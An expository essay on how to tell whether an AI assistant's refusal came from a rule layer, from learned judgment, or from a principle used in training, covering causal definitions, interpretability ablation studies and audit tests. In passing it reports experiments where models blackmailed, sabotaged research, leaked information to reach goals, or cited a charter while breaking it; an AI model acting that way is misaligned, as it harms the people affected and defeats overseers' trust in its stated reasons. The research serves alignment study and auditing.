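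Urbaniak and colleagues defend giving a preempted cause a nonzero score, arguing that the preemption might have failed. That makes sense when nobody knows which route was active, but less sense when somebody does. In one of their examples, a man poisons a traveller's water with a dose that is rarely fatal, and a second man empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst. The second man scores 1/2 and the poisoner 1/8, though they concede that the 1/8 does not reflect any responsibility for the death. It comes from averaging over cases in which the second man did nothing.

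The measure's ranking of causes seems sound on simple models. The team built an artificial model with ordinary, overdetermined, preempted and irrelevant causes, and the scores passed all ten of the checks they report as results. They had considered two more, but those results didn't stand out from sampling noise. Sampling also makes larger models manageable. In a larger version of the rock-throwing example, an exact search for causes exceeded its one-hour limit at about 17 variables, while the sampling method continued to between 73 and 145. It identified the right cause more than 85 percent of the time up to about 60 variables. In the worst case, where only one witness among a great many reveals the dependence, sampling saves no computation. The arbiters considered here have only a few variables, so an engineer can examine every witness and doesn't need the average.

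These measures do not make up for a missing log. Suppose a rule and a network each object independently to half of all requests, and an auditor knows only that the assistant refused. Both parts objected in a third of such refusals, and in those cases the pair is the actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. But Urbaniak and colleagues show that a single part always outscores the pair if the weights favor smaller sets, as one of their guarantees requires. An auditor who reported only the highest-scoring set would then never find overdetermination.

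## When the rule also shaped the learned judgment in training

Measures of contribution treat the rule and the learned judgment as separate contributors. That is reasonable if a company adds its own privacy rule to a network that another firm trained on unrelated material. But developers often use a written principle both as a rule that the system applies to each request and as training material for the learned component. When the two then agree, it may be because both come from that principle.

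### One principle, two routes

Let T be 1 if the company adopted the principle "do not disclose health information without consent". Let H be 1 if moral judgment learned from other data would be enough to make the learned component object to this request. When the employer asks for the diagnosis:

R = T

L = T OR H

V = R OR L

T stands for the company's decision to adopt the principle, not the abstract principle. R equals T because the request meets the rule's other conditions. Setting T to 0 means that the engineers neither install the rule nor train on the principle, while the other training data stay the same.

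| Intervention | Verdict if H = 0 | Verdict if H = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | refuse | refuse |
| Set R to 0 | refuse | refuse |
| Set L to 0 | refuse | refuse |
| Set T to 0 | permit | refuse |

If H is 0, neither the rule nor the network is a but-for cause of the refusal, but the adopted principle is. Switching off the rule would not prevent the refusal, because the network learned the same principle, and overriding the network would leave the rule in place. Without the principle, neither would have produced a refusal. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the rule's firing is only part of a cause, while T = 1 is a full cause.

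The two parts also protect the employee less than they appear to. Suppose the principle mentions diagnoses but not the dates of sick leave. The rule won't block a request for the dates, and a network that learned about health privacy only from that principle may allow the request too.

The three equations reduce to V = T OR H, so if H is 1, the refusal no longer depends on T. This is the same structure as the parallel vote, one step earlier in the causal chain. The definitions then give different answers about the principle, as they did about the rule.

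Real training is less reliable than the equation for L. In the earlier example, deleting the rule would turn 30 of 1,000 refusals into disclosures. Suppose that if the company had never adopted the principle, the trained network would have let 400 of those requests through, including the same 30. An engineer who only switches off the rule would miss the other 370 refusals that depend on the principle through its effect on training.

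### How a written principle enters training

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant using about ten written principles instead of human labels for harmful answers. In the first stage, a model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticizes it using a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune (further train) a model on the final revisions. In the second stage, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle. The researchers use these choices to train another model to score answers, and the scores become the reward in reinforcement learning.

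With this method, the principles determine which answers the model learns to give, but the model does not learn their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text as well. The developers put the relevant safety policy in a model's prompt, collect reasoning and answers that refer to it, and delete the policy from the prompts before training on the results. The trained model can then recall the policy without seeing it in the prompt. In a hybrid system, the log could therefore contain a rule-layer entry and a passage of the network's reasoning that both cite the privacy principle, and both citations would have the same origin.

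Some methods from 2026 also train models on documents about the principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used documents discussing the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, along with fictional stories about AIs that act in line with it. The intended result, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) put it in the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, is that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

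In other methods, a principle affects the verdict only through the prompt. *Reflect* (2026) puts the principles in the prompt and has the model criticize and revise its own answer, without any training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains the model but pairs each training prompt with a randomly chosen constitution, so the model learns to reason about whatever principles it receives. If a company gives such a model a new principle, L equals H, and deleting the principle from the prompt is a fair test of whether the verdict depends on it. This no longer holds if the company later trains the model on the revised answers, which *Reflect* recommends to save computation.

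### Training with and without the principle

Several teams have compared models trained with and without a set of principles. Their models have no separate rule layer, so the results apply to the equation for L and not to a whole hybrid system.

Moral judgment can come from data that contain no rule. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch and found that extra documents describing well-behaved AI lowered misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Whether such judgment is enough varies by principle. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares ten models under four constitutions for medical ethics. Scores for beneficence, the duty to do good for the patient, started near the maximum and barely changed under any constitution, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most.

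Both values of H seem to appear in an experiment by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes under a charter of seven clauses. The researchers trained some models on documents about the charter and others on unrelated text, then trained all of them on examples of correct choices that covered only five of the clauses. On those five, both groups followed the charter fully, so the documents made no difference. On the other two, the charter documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in a larger model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one.

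The result for the five clauses counts as H = 1 only if T means the charter documents. The researchers built the examples to follow the charter too. If a company writes example answers because it has adopted a principle, those answers are part of T, and a comparison that leaves them in place will underestimate the principle's effect.

Kutasov and colleagues isolated the effect of written instructions more cleanly. Their starting model misbehaved in 22 percent of tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as an instruction to work openly within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant also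 resisted in these transcripts, but training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent. The instructions affected the model's behavior even though they appeared in neither the training data nor the test.

The evidence on the constitution itself is harder to interpret. Documents about it, combined with the stories, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, but Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used a better control in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained small add-on modules on two sets of about 18,000 documents, produced in nearly the same way. One set was based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work with no moral content. In simulated tasks where a model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal, the constitution module almost eliminated leaks. A summary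 of the constitution in the prompt helped less, and it had no significant effect in a separate set of misalignment tests. For these models, then, deleting the summary from the prompt would show little of the effect the constitution can have through training.

Even if models trained with and without a text behave differently, the text's recommendations may not be the cause. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares models trained on stories of AIs choosing well, on stories of AIs choosing badly, and on neither. On questions close to the stories, the models ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, however, the two kinds of story gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no stories. OpenAI suggests that the stories may have helped by making the topic more prominent. To show that the privacy principle itself made a difference, a company would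 therefore need to compare its network with one trained on the same number of documents about health privacy that don't recommend the principle.

The effect may also come from a whole set of rules rather than the one the company cites. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on five written rules and then rewarded them for breaking the rule against helping people cause serious harm. The earlier training slowed the change but did not prevent it. A model trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule did not explain the slowdown.

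### Triggering and structuring causes

In the philosopher Fred Dretske's terms, the employer's request is a triggering cause and the training that came before it is a structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines a triggering cause as an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is what makes the triggering cause produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired the thermostat that way.

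When the employer asks for the diagnosis, the request is the triggering cause of the refusal. The company's adoption of the principle is a structuring cause, because it led the engineers to write the rule and train the network so that such a request produces a refusal. Is being a structuring cause enough to say that the principle caused this decision?

If H is 0, there is a good case for saying so. Ludwig explains that a structuring cause works by bringing about a condition that the effect needs. The refusal needed a rule or a network that would object, and without the principle the assistant would have had neither. If H is 1, the other data would have produced an objecting network anyway, as if two electricians had each been ready to wire the thermostat. In that case, Dretske's distinction doesn't solve the problem of two sufficient causes, because the same problem arises about what produced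 the network.

Ludwig objects to using structuring causes to explain why people act. When we ask why someone opened a window, we want to know what they wanted and believed, not how they learned to open windows. Even if we believed that a person had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still explain their actions by their reasons. Similarly, if an exact copy of the assistant's network had formed by accident, it would refuse the employer for whatever reasons the original does, although no company had trained it on any principle.

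This objection is convincing if "the principle caused this decision" is meant to give the assistant's reason. It is weaker if the company is only making a causal claim, since causes can lie far in the past. The person who wired the thermostat helped cause the heater to come on last night, even though nobody consulted them. A company could avoid the ambiguity by writing "the assistant refused because we built and trained it to follow this principle", provided it can show that the refusal depended on this.

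Recalling the text of a principle while deciding is poor evidence of following it, so a model's recall does not settle the objection, even though the principle then figures in its reasoning. Some of the models that Baines and colleagues trained quoted phrases from the charter, used its concepts to narrow the options, and then made the profitable choice that broke it. In another of their tests, the charter and profit favored the same ship in every training example. A model that had learned the charter from documents then followed it 90 percent of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 2 percent of the examples to favor profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 percent, yet this model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

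### Does the principle get credit for everything?

Training on the principle changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine all its outputs. If shaping the network were enough to make the principle a cause, it would be a cause of every output, including refusals, answers about meeting times and mistakes. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics made a related complaint about Dretske's theory. They wanted an explanation of each individual case, but the theory explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement.

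Ludwig gives another reason not to assume that an influence on one behavior extends to others. If I believe you have insulted me, I might do nothing, insult you back or plan your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. The history that established one of these responses doesn't explain the others. Similarly, training on health privacy might or might not contribute to a later refusal to reveal a colleague's salary.

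The best reply is to require that the particular verdict depend on the principle. The test is whether the assistant would still have refused the request if the company had never adopted the principle but had otherwise trained it the same way. The assistant would have answered the question about the meeting time the same way, so the principle was not a but-for cause of that answer, however much it changed the weights. For the diagnosis, the principle was a but-for cause if H is 0. If H is 1, the company can make only the weaker claim that the principle was enough.

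It is hard to prove that a learned judgment depended on a rule used in training. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes an exact comparison for a single passage of 194 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The two training runs had to be identical to the last bit until the passage appeared, at step 200 of 9,536, and free of random variation afterwards. Testing a principle that shaped thousands of training documents would require changing all of them. It is much easier to show that training improved a model's average behavior. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model with 5 percent of its training data devoted to beneficial traits beat an equally trained baseline on 44 of 53 tests, but this doesn't identify which of the model's decisions would have been different without that data.

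Compliance rates for similar cases can at least set a lower limit on the probability of necessity. On the two clauses missing from the examples, the larger model that Baines and colleagues tested complied in 53 of every 100 cases with the charter documents and in 19 without them. Even if all 19 were among the 53, the other 34 depended on the documents. So for a compliant choice picked at random from the 53, the probability of necessity is at least 34/53, about 64 percent. For the smaller model, the lower limit is 11/37, about 30 percent. With no further information about the case, a company could say that its principle was probably a but-for cause of a particular refusal if its figures were like the larger model's, but not if they were like the smaller model's.

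## Backup components inside neural networks

The learned component has so far been a single variable, L, in the model of the assistant. But a neural network contains thousands of parts, many of which do similar work, so anyone who examines it to find out what produced L = 1 faces the same problem. Suppose some parts respond to the missing consent and others to the harm the employee might suffer, and either group would be enough for "refuse". Disabling one group then leaves L at 1, just as the assistant still refused when the rule was switched off.

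Separating the effect of a rule from that of learned moral judgment is even harder when one network produces both. A model that learned a privacy policy through deliberative alignment can use the same weights to recall the policy and to identify other reasons against a request. An engineer can't switch off the rule and leave the moral judgment in place, because no line of code separates them. The engineer first has to find the parts responsible for each, usually by removing parts and seeing what changes.

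### Removal and patching

A language model reads text as a series of tokens and processes it in layers. Each layer contains neurons and attention heads, and the heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which the model uses to compute a score for every possible next token.

To remove a head, researchers replace its output with zero or with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, they replace it with the same head's output on another input. Mueller gives an example from grammar. After "The manager", a model should score "is" above "are" as the next word. Researchers record a head's output on "The managers", insert it while the model processes "The manager", and measure how far the scores move toward "are".

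Patching can run in two directions. Let the clean input be the employer's request with no consent on file, which the network refuses, and let the corrupted input be the same request with consent, which it permits. Noising runs the clean input and inserts one part's corrupted activity. Denoising runs the corrupted input and inserts one part's clean activity. If two parts, A and B, both favor refusal on the clean input only, the tests of A give:

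| Test of part A | Either part is enough (OR) | Both parts are needed (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | still refuses | now permits |
| Denoising | now refuses | still permits |

Noising is a form of the but-for test, so it misses both parts of an OR. Denoising tests whether a component's activity was enough on its own, so it finds both parts of an OR but misses both parts of an AND.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two tests measure different quantities. The difference is an interaction term, which reflects how much a part's effect depends on the rest of the network:

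interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If a changed verdict counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, the interaction is 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR and 1 − 0 = +1 for the AND. Current research uses noising by default, so the usual measure of a part's importance includes this interaction without reporting it separately.

### Heads that take over

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. In a 2023 study, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few "name mover" heads help write the correct name to the output. When the researchers removed them, other heads that had seemed unimportant did the same job, so the researchers called these "backup name movers".

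Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin only to 2.29. Removing the eight documented backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

Patching gives a similar result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. One name mover has the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but its interaction with the rest of the network is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, the twelfth largest.

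Also in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which later layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, compensated for the loss of an earlier one. Researchers now call all such effects "self-repair." According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the most systematic study, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda in 2024, traced self-repair partly to a step that rescales the residual stream and partly to a few neurons. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

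Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The name movers correspond to Suzy's rock and the backups to Billy's. While the primary part is active, something cancels the backup's effect, so removing one part at a time never reveals the backup. Mueller thinks single removals would still find the primary part, and researchers could then remove it and see which parts begin to matter. In GPT-2 small, however, removing all three name movers reduces the margin by only about a tenth, and Gong and colleagues point out that standard methods can underestimate the primary parts as well as the backups.

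Simultaneous overdetermination is harder to find because neither part stands out as a place to start. Testing every combination of parts would take far too long, so Mueller recommends using both noising and denoising. Mueller argues against settling for a quick search that misses a few parts, because networks may store some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss parts behind those kinds. Moral prohibitions could be one such kind, since developers often train the same prohibition into a model in several ways.

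In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where duplicate parts often add to each other's effect instead.

### Has anyone found simultaneous overdetermination since?

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found partial evidence of backup components in a small model, GPT-2 small. They searched for connections that behave like an OR, using one search with noising and another with denoising. They labeled a connection OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising did, and additive if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same part. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. The OR connections into a given part came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads were interchangeable.

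An OR alone is consistent with both preemption and overdetermination, but denoising provides some evidence for overdetermination. It inserts a part's activity from the clean input, where the other parts were also working. A backup that was dormant on the clean input would have no useful activity to insert, just as restoring the idle guard's actual value, G = 0, would not produce a refusal. The OR connections therefore seem to have been strong enough already on the clean input, as simultaneous overdetermination requires.

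This evidence is limited to what is enough to activate one part of the network, and doesn't cover what is enough for the final answer. The labels also depend on where each search stops. Chen and colleagues keep about the same number of connections from both searches, and warn that a mismatch in size can make an additive connection look like an OR or an AND. The number of connections they find of each type also depends on the search method. Claims about larger models are still mostly expectations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who include Mueller, wrote in June 2026 that overdetermination and preemption are likely to be common because networks contain so much redundancy.

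### Looking for backups after a removal

Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, looks for backups directly. ("Ablation" is the usual technical word for removal.) The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. For every other head, the method measures how much removing that head changes the output, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already gone:

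score = effect with the primary set gone − effect in the intact model

A dormant backup has little effect in the first measurement, on the intact model, and a large effect in the second, so its score is high. An irrelevant head has little effect in both. Gong and colleagues prove that the second measurement can be necessary, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can give identical results on every test of individual heads in the intact model.

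The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, where eight of the 141 candidate heads were documented backups. Given one documented backup and one other head at random, the method ranked the backup higher 94 percent of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model scored 67 percent, and simple removal scored 60 percent. The result also depends on removing the right heads. The researchers picked 16 sets of three heads from 5,000 random ones, choosing those that most closely matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. When they removed those sets instead, the method scored 40 percent, slightly worse than chance.

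To check that the backups keep the answer right, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while freezing the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This is the test in Halpern's 2015 definition of cause, with the backups as the witness. It was only a thought experiment for the assistant's guard, but researchers can run it on a neural network. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. Freezing the eight heads the method ranked highest lowered the margin by 0.90. Most of the margin remained even then, so these heads were not the only other components supporting the right name.

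The method's results are weaker outside this well-studied example. In eight other models, the heads it selected accounted more fully for how the model continues repeated text than randomly chosen heads did, but they beat a stricter control in only five. The scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, though the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to know the primary heads in advance, and none have been documented for moral judgment as well as the name movers have for their task.

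Not all of the documented backups behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Another behaves as a backup should, contributing 0.05 to the margin in the intact model and 0.31 after the name movers are removed. Another lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 after the removal.

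Because of such reversals, removing more parts doesn't always do more damage. Replacing the activity of all 144 heads with activity from a prompt containing different names lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads push the output toward the right name when the circuit works, but toward the wrong one when it doesn't.

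### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that self-repair often happens without another part taking over. Suppose one part raises the right answer's score by 4 points and a second part subtracts a quarter of whatever the first adds, for a total of 3. If a researcher removes the first part, the second has nothing to subtract from, and the total falls to 0. The loss is 3 points instead of the expected 4 because the second part has stopped subtracting, though it can look as if something made up the missing point. Ahmad and colleagues call a part like the second one a counterweight.

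They tested this on four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether factual statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied their signal gradually. At a dose of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. At each dose λ they measured how much a later part contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a line:

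contribution = own effect + γλ

A part with a negative γ, which the researchers call a counterweight, contributes more as the core signal fades, while a part with a positive γ passes that signal on. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They chose parts whose weights visibly favor or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion may not hold for whole networks. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at two doses in between, depending on the model.

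Deleting a component gives only one point, so it cannot show the shape of the response. A backup that switches on when the primary part fails should stay flat at first and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the name task, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven are documented backups. Two other backups barely responded. The steepest slope by far belonged to a head already known to suppress whatever word the model is about to give.

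The October result is good evidence against the view that a backup head stays inactive until another head fails. It is weaker evidence for a strictly proportional response, because the extra doses lay between those already used to fit the line, and a curve predicted them better than the line did. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core weakens. The head need not oppose the right answer in the intact model, since it can go from helping a little to helping a lot. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups together added 0.57 to the margin directly before the removal and 1.68 after it, so these heads were already contributing and then contributed more.

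The freezing test cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight that merely stops pushing against the right answer. A counterweight frozen at its normal output keeps pushing, so the margin falls in that case too. The conditional score is more useful. A counterweight that merely stops pushing has less effect after the removal, so its score should be negative. The high scores of the documented backups suggest that many of them do more than stop pushing against the right answer.

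Together, the two results show that preemption describes GPT-2 small poorly, because these heads operate from the start. The model behaves more like a weighted sum in which the second input's weight grows as the first input shrinks.

When a network refuses a request, whether a part is a backup or a counterweight affects what an engineer can report. Suppose the engineer disables the heads that recall the privacy policy, the network still refuses, and another part's contribution to the refusal rises sharply. If that part was a pure counterweight, its contribution rose because it stopped pushing toward disclosure. It was therefore not a second ground for refusing, and something else kept the refusal in place.

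Ahmad and colleagues also question what it means to remove part of a network. The rule layer is often at R = 0, its state when a rule doesn't fire, but a head has no comparable "off" state. Replacing one name mover's output with its average put that output outside the range set by the paired prompts in 40 percent of cases, so some of the resulting change may come from giving later layers an unnatural input.

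### Damage from any disturbance

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured how much damage comes from the disturbance alone when a block is removed from MambaVision, a family of image classifiers built from Mamba and attention blocks. For each block they removed, they ran a control that disturbed the network at the same place and by the same amount, but with the values shuffled so that they no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

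On 50,000 images, removing a single block of the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The control, a shuffled version of the disturbance, lowered it by nearly the same amount, with an average difference within about 0.04 points. In two classifiers built only from attention, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points and 1.0 point more than the control did, so comparing against the control can reveal the loss of what a block computes. In MambaVision, removing one block at a time caused little such loss.

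When its six Mamba blocks were removed together, the smallest model lost 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. Without its six attention blocks, it lost 20.6 points, 7 times the sum. Shuffled disturbances of all six blocks also did more damage together than separately, but only by factors of 1.6 and 2.5, even when the shuffling preserved how the disturbances lined up. So the blocks compensate for one another, and tests on single blocks greatly understate what they contribute as a group.

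But for three of the four most strongly interacting pairs of blocks, the shuffled disturbances accounted for nearly all of the extra damage. So if an engineer disables two groups of heads in the assistant's network and sees more damage than the separate tests predicted, the engineer can't conclude that the groups were backups for each other, because two other disturbances of the same size might have had the same effect.

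### Experiments on moral judgments

These experiments concern names, facts and images. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) applied patching and removal to moral judgments in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child", and measured how much more each model favored approving words after the better phrase than after the worse one. In each model they picked ten heads that strongly affected the answer and tested them on 227 new pairs that five annotators had checked.

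Across the models, removing the ten heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 23 percent when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 18 percent when it didn't. On 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, a public set of moral test questions, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

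The same heads mattered just as much for judgments of etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence, so an engineer who disabled them to test the assistant's moral judgment would also impair its other evaluations. The pattern of activity associated with moral words was more specific to morality. In seven of the eight smaller models, altering it weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 percent and other preferences less. Testing such a pattern, or "direction", also avoids one source of redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing a single unit from a small language model barely changed its predictions because training had spread each feature over many units. Removing a direction removes the feature from all those units at once.

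About three fifths of the difference on the ETHICS scenarios remained after the removal of the ten heads. Other heads may have been producing this remainder all along, may have taken over after the removal, or may have stopped counteracting it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to measure the remaining heads before and after the removal, as in conditional co-ablation. Nobody appears to have published such a test for moral verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that altering moral directions shifts a model's moral behavior, but this does not rule out backup components. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of neurons that respond to ethical prompts, leaves causal interventions for later work.

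One of Liga and colleagues' results suggests that whatever survives a removal may not come from backups. When the models had to choose between two options labeled A and B, removing the ten heads usually weakened the preference for the better option, but strengthened it in two of the 14 models.

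## Experiments that tell the cases apart

Engineers design the connection between a rule layer and a learned component, so it is much easier to test than the backups inside a neural network, which nobody designs and researchers have to search for. Suppose an auditor knows that the assistant refused to disclose the diagnosis and that both parts objected, but not which of the five designs it uses. Six tests can help the auditor find out, though none can identify every design by itself.

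### Removing each part, then both

The auditor first sends the employer's request four times: with both parts on, with the rule off, with the learned judgment off, and with both off. In all five designs, the assistant refuses in the first three runs and discloses the diagnosis in the fourth. This result shows that either part alone was enough for a refusal and that the system had no third ground for refusing. It doesn't show whether one part preempted the other.

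If the assistant discloses the diagnosis when only the rule is turned off, the rule was a but-for cause of the refusal. If it still refuses when both the rule and the learned judgment are turned off, something else is also blocking the request, such as a filter run by the model's vendor. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse harmful requests, a safety filter blocked 2 percent of the requests.

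A third ground is likely when many conditions can each block a request. Arunkumar V checked every combination of facts in simplified versions of real rule systems. Of the 3,428 combinations that led to a denial of US federal student aid, 3,246 had at least two sufficient reasons. The proportion among real applicants may differ, because this count treats all combinations as equally common. Testing every combination of n possible grounds takes 2ⁿ runs, or 4 for two grounds and 1,024 for ten.

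### Reversing the rule

Forcing the rule layer to output "permit", rather than deleting the rule, distinguishes fixed priority from the other cases. Under fixed priority, that output overrides the learned component's refusal. In the vote, the guard and the filter, the refusal stands.

A weighted sum can look like fixed priority in this test. If "permit" counts as 0, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the assistant still refuses. If "permit" counts as −1, the total falls to 0 and the assistant discloses the diagnosis, as it would under fixed priority. To tell the two designs apart, the auditor can restore the rule and reverse the learned judgment. The total is again 0, so a weighted-sum system discloses the diagnosis, while a fixed-priority system follows the rule and refuses.

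A test that reverses the rule needs a control if a language model reads the rule as text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests models that use a written policy to decide whether content is safe. When a more lenient policy changed a verdict, it changed it from "unsafe" to "safe" at least 99 percent of the time. But listing the safe conditions before the unsafe ones also pushed three of the models toward "safe". An auditor should therefore try rewording the rule without changing its meaning, and discount any effect of the reversal that rewording alone also produces.

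### Reading the order of steps

Removal and reversal give the same results for the vote, the guard and the filter, so the auditor needs the log to tell them apart. The auditor can identify a guard or a filter from the same entries that show a backup did not operate, and can identify a vote if the log shows that the arbiter used both answers.

Timestamps aren't enough to tell the cases apart, because the rule check will usually finish first even if the arbiter waits for both answers. The auditor can instead delay the rule check by a few seconds. An arbiter that acts on the first objection will then act on the network's, while one that waits for both answers will still use both.

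### Recording more than the verdict

The weighted sum is easiest to recognize from its score. When the auditor removes the rule, the score halves but the verdict stays the same.

If the learned component's output varies between runs, the auditor should also record how often the assistant refuses. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated sampling to study how a hint can shift the distribution of a model's answers even if the model's reasoning never mentions the hint. Suppose, as before, that the network refuses the employer's request in 93 percent of runs. With the rule off, four reruns have about a 75 percent chance of all ending in refusal. The auditor would need 42 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disclosure.

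The reason an assistant gives for refusing can also help tell the cases apart, if the assistant names a specific rule and stops naming it when the rule is turned off. A vague appeal to ethics is much weaker evidence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 70 percent of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason and 6 percent cited a policy, so an assistant may well cite ethics whether or not a rule fired.

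Auditors who use a language model to read many explanations should carefully choose what to ask it. Arunkumar V found that judge models passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the cited reasons were correct, but a strong judge detected the misleading ones when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the denial.

If the description of the outcome includes every detail of manner and timing, anything that affects a detail becomes a cause. A rule check that delays the reply by three milliseconds would then be a cause of "a refusal at exactly that moment". Lee and Bareinboim reply that a question implies a contrast, and that the outcome should be described in no more detail than that contrast requires. "Why did the assistant refuse?" contrasts refusing with disclosing, and "Why did it refuse on privacy grounds?" contrasts one kind of refusal with another. The auditor should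 write down the outcome before running the tests, to avoid choosing the one that gives the most convenient answer.

### Adding the rule where neither part objects

When the employer asks what time a meeting starts, neither the rules nor the learned judgment objects. The auditor can add a temporary rule against disclosing meeting times and ask again. All five designs then refuse, which shows that a rule's objection is enough by itself, because an arbiter that required both objections would still answer.

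Turning off the learned judgment also tests whether the rule is enough on its own, but it requires the auditor to override the network. In the meeting-time test, the network works normally and has no objection of its own. The result still doesn't show what the rule did when the rule and the network both objected, because a guard that blocks disclosure of the meeting time would have done nothing when the network refused to disclose the diagnosis.

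### Finding requests on which the parts disagree

The last test is to collect requests on which the rule and the network disagree, and see which one prevails. The auditor can do this without changing the system. If the rule permits a request and the network's judgment is against it, the verdict gives the same information as reversing the rule would.

The table compares the five designs, assuming a threshold of 0.5 for the weighted sum and an assistant that cites every part whose answer it used.

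| Test | Parallel vote | Guard | Filter | Fixed priority | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove either part | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Remove both parts | disclose | disclose | disclose | disclose | disclose |
| Reverse the rule | refuse | refuse | refuse | disclose | refuse, or disclose if "permit" subtracts |
| Read the log | arbiter used both answers | guard left the proposed refusal alone | network never had the option to disclose | arbiter dropped the network's answer | arbiter added both answers |
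| Remove the rule, record the score | no score | no score | no score | no score | 1.2 falls to 0.6 |
| Remove the rule, record the ground cited | two grounds become one | network both times | rule, then network | rule, then network | two grounds become one |
| Add the rule where neither part objects | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Find a request to which only the rule objects | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

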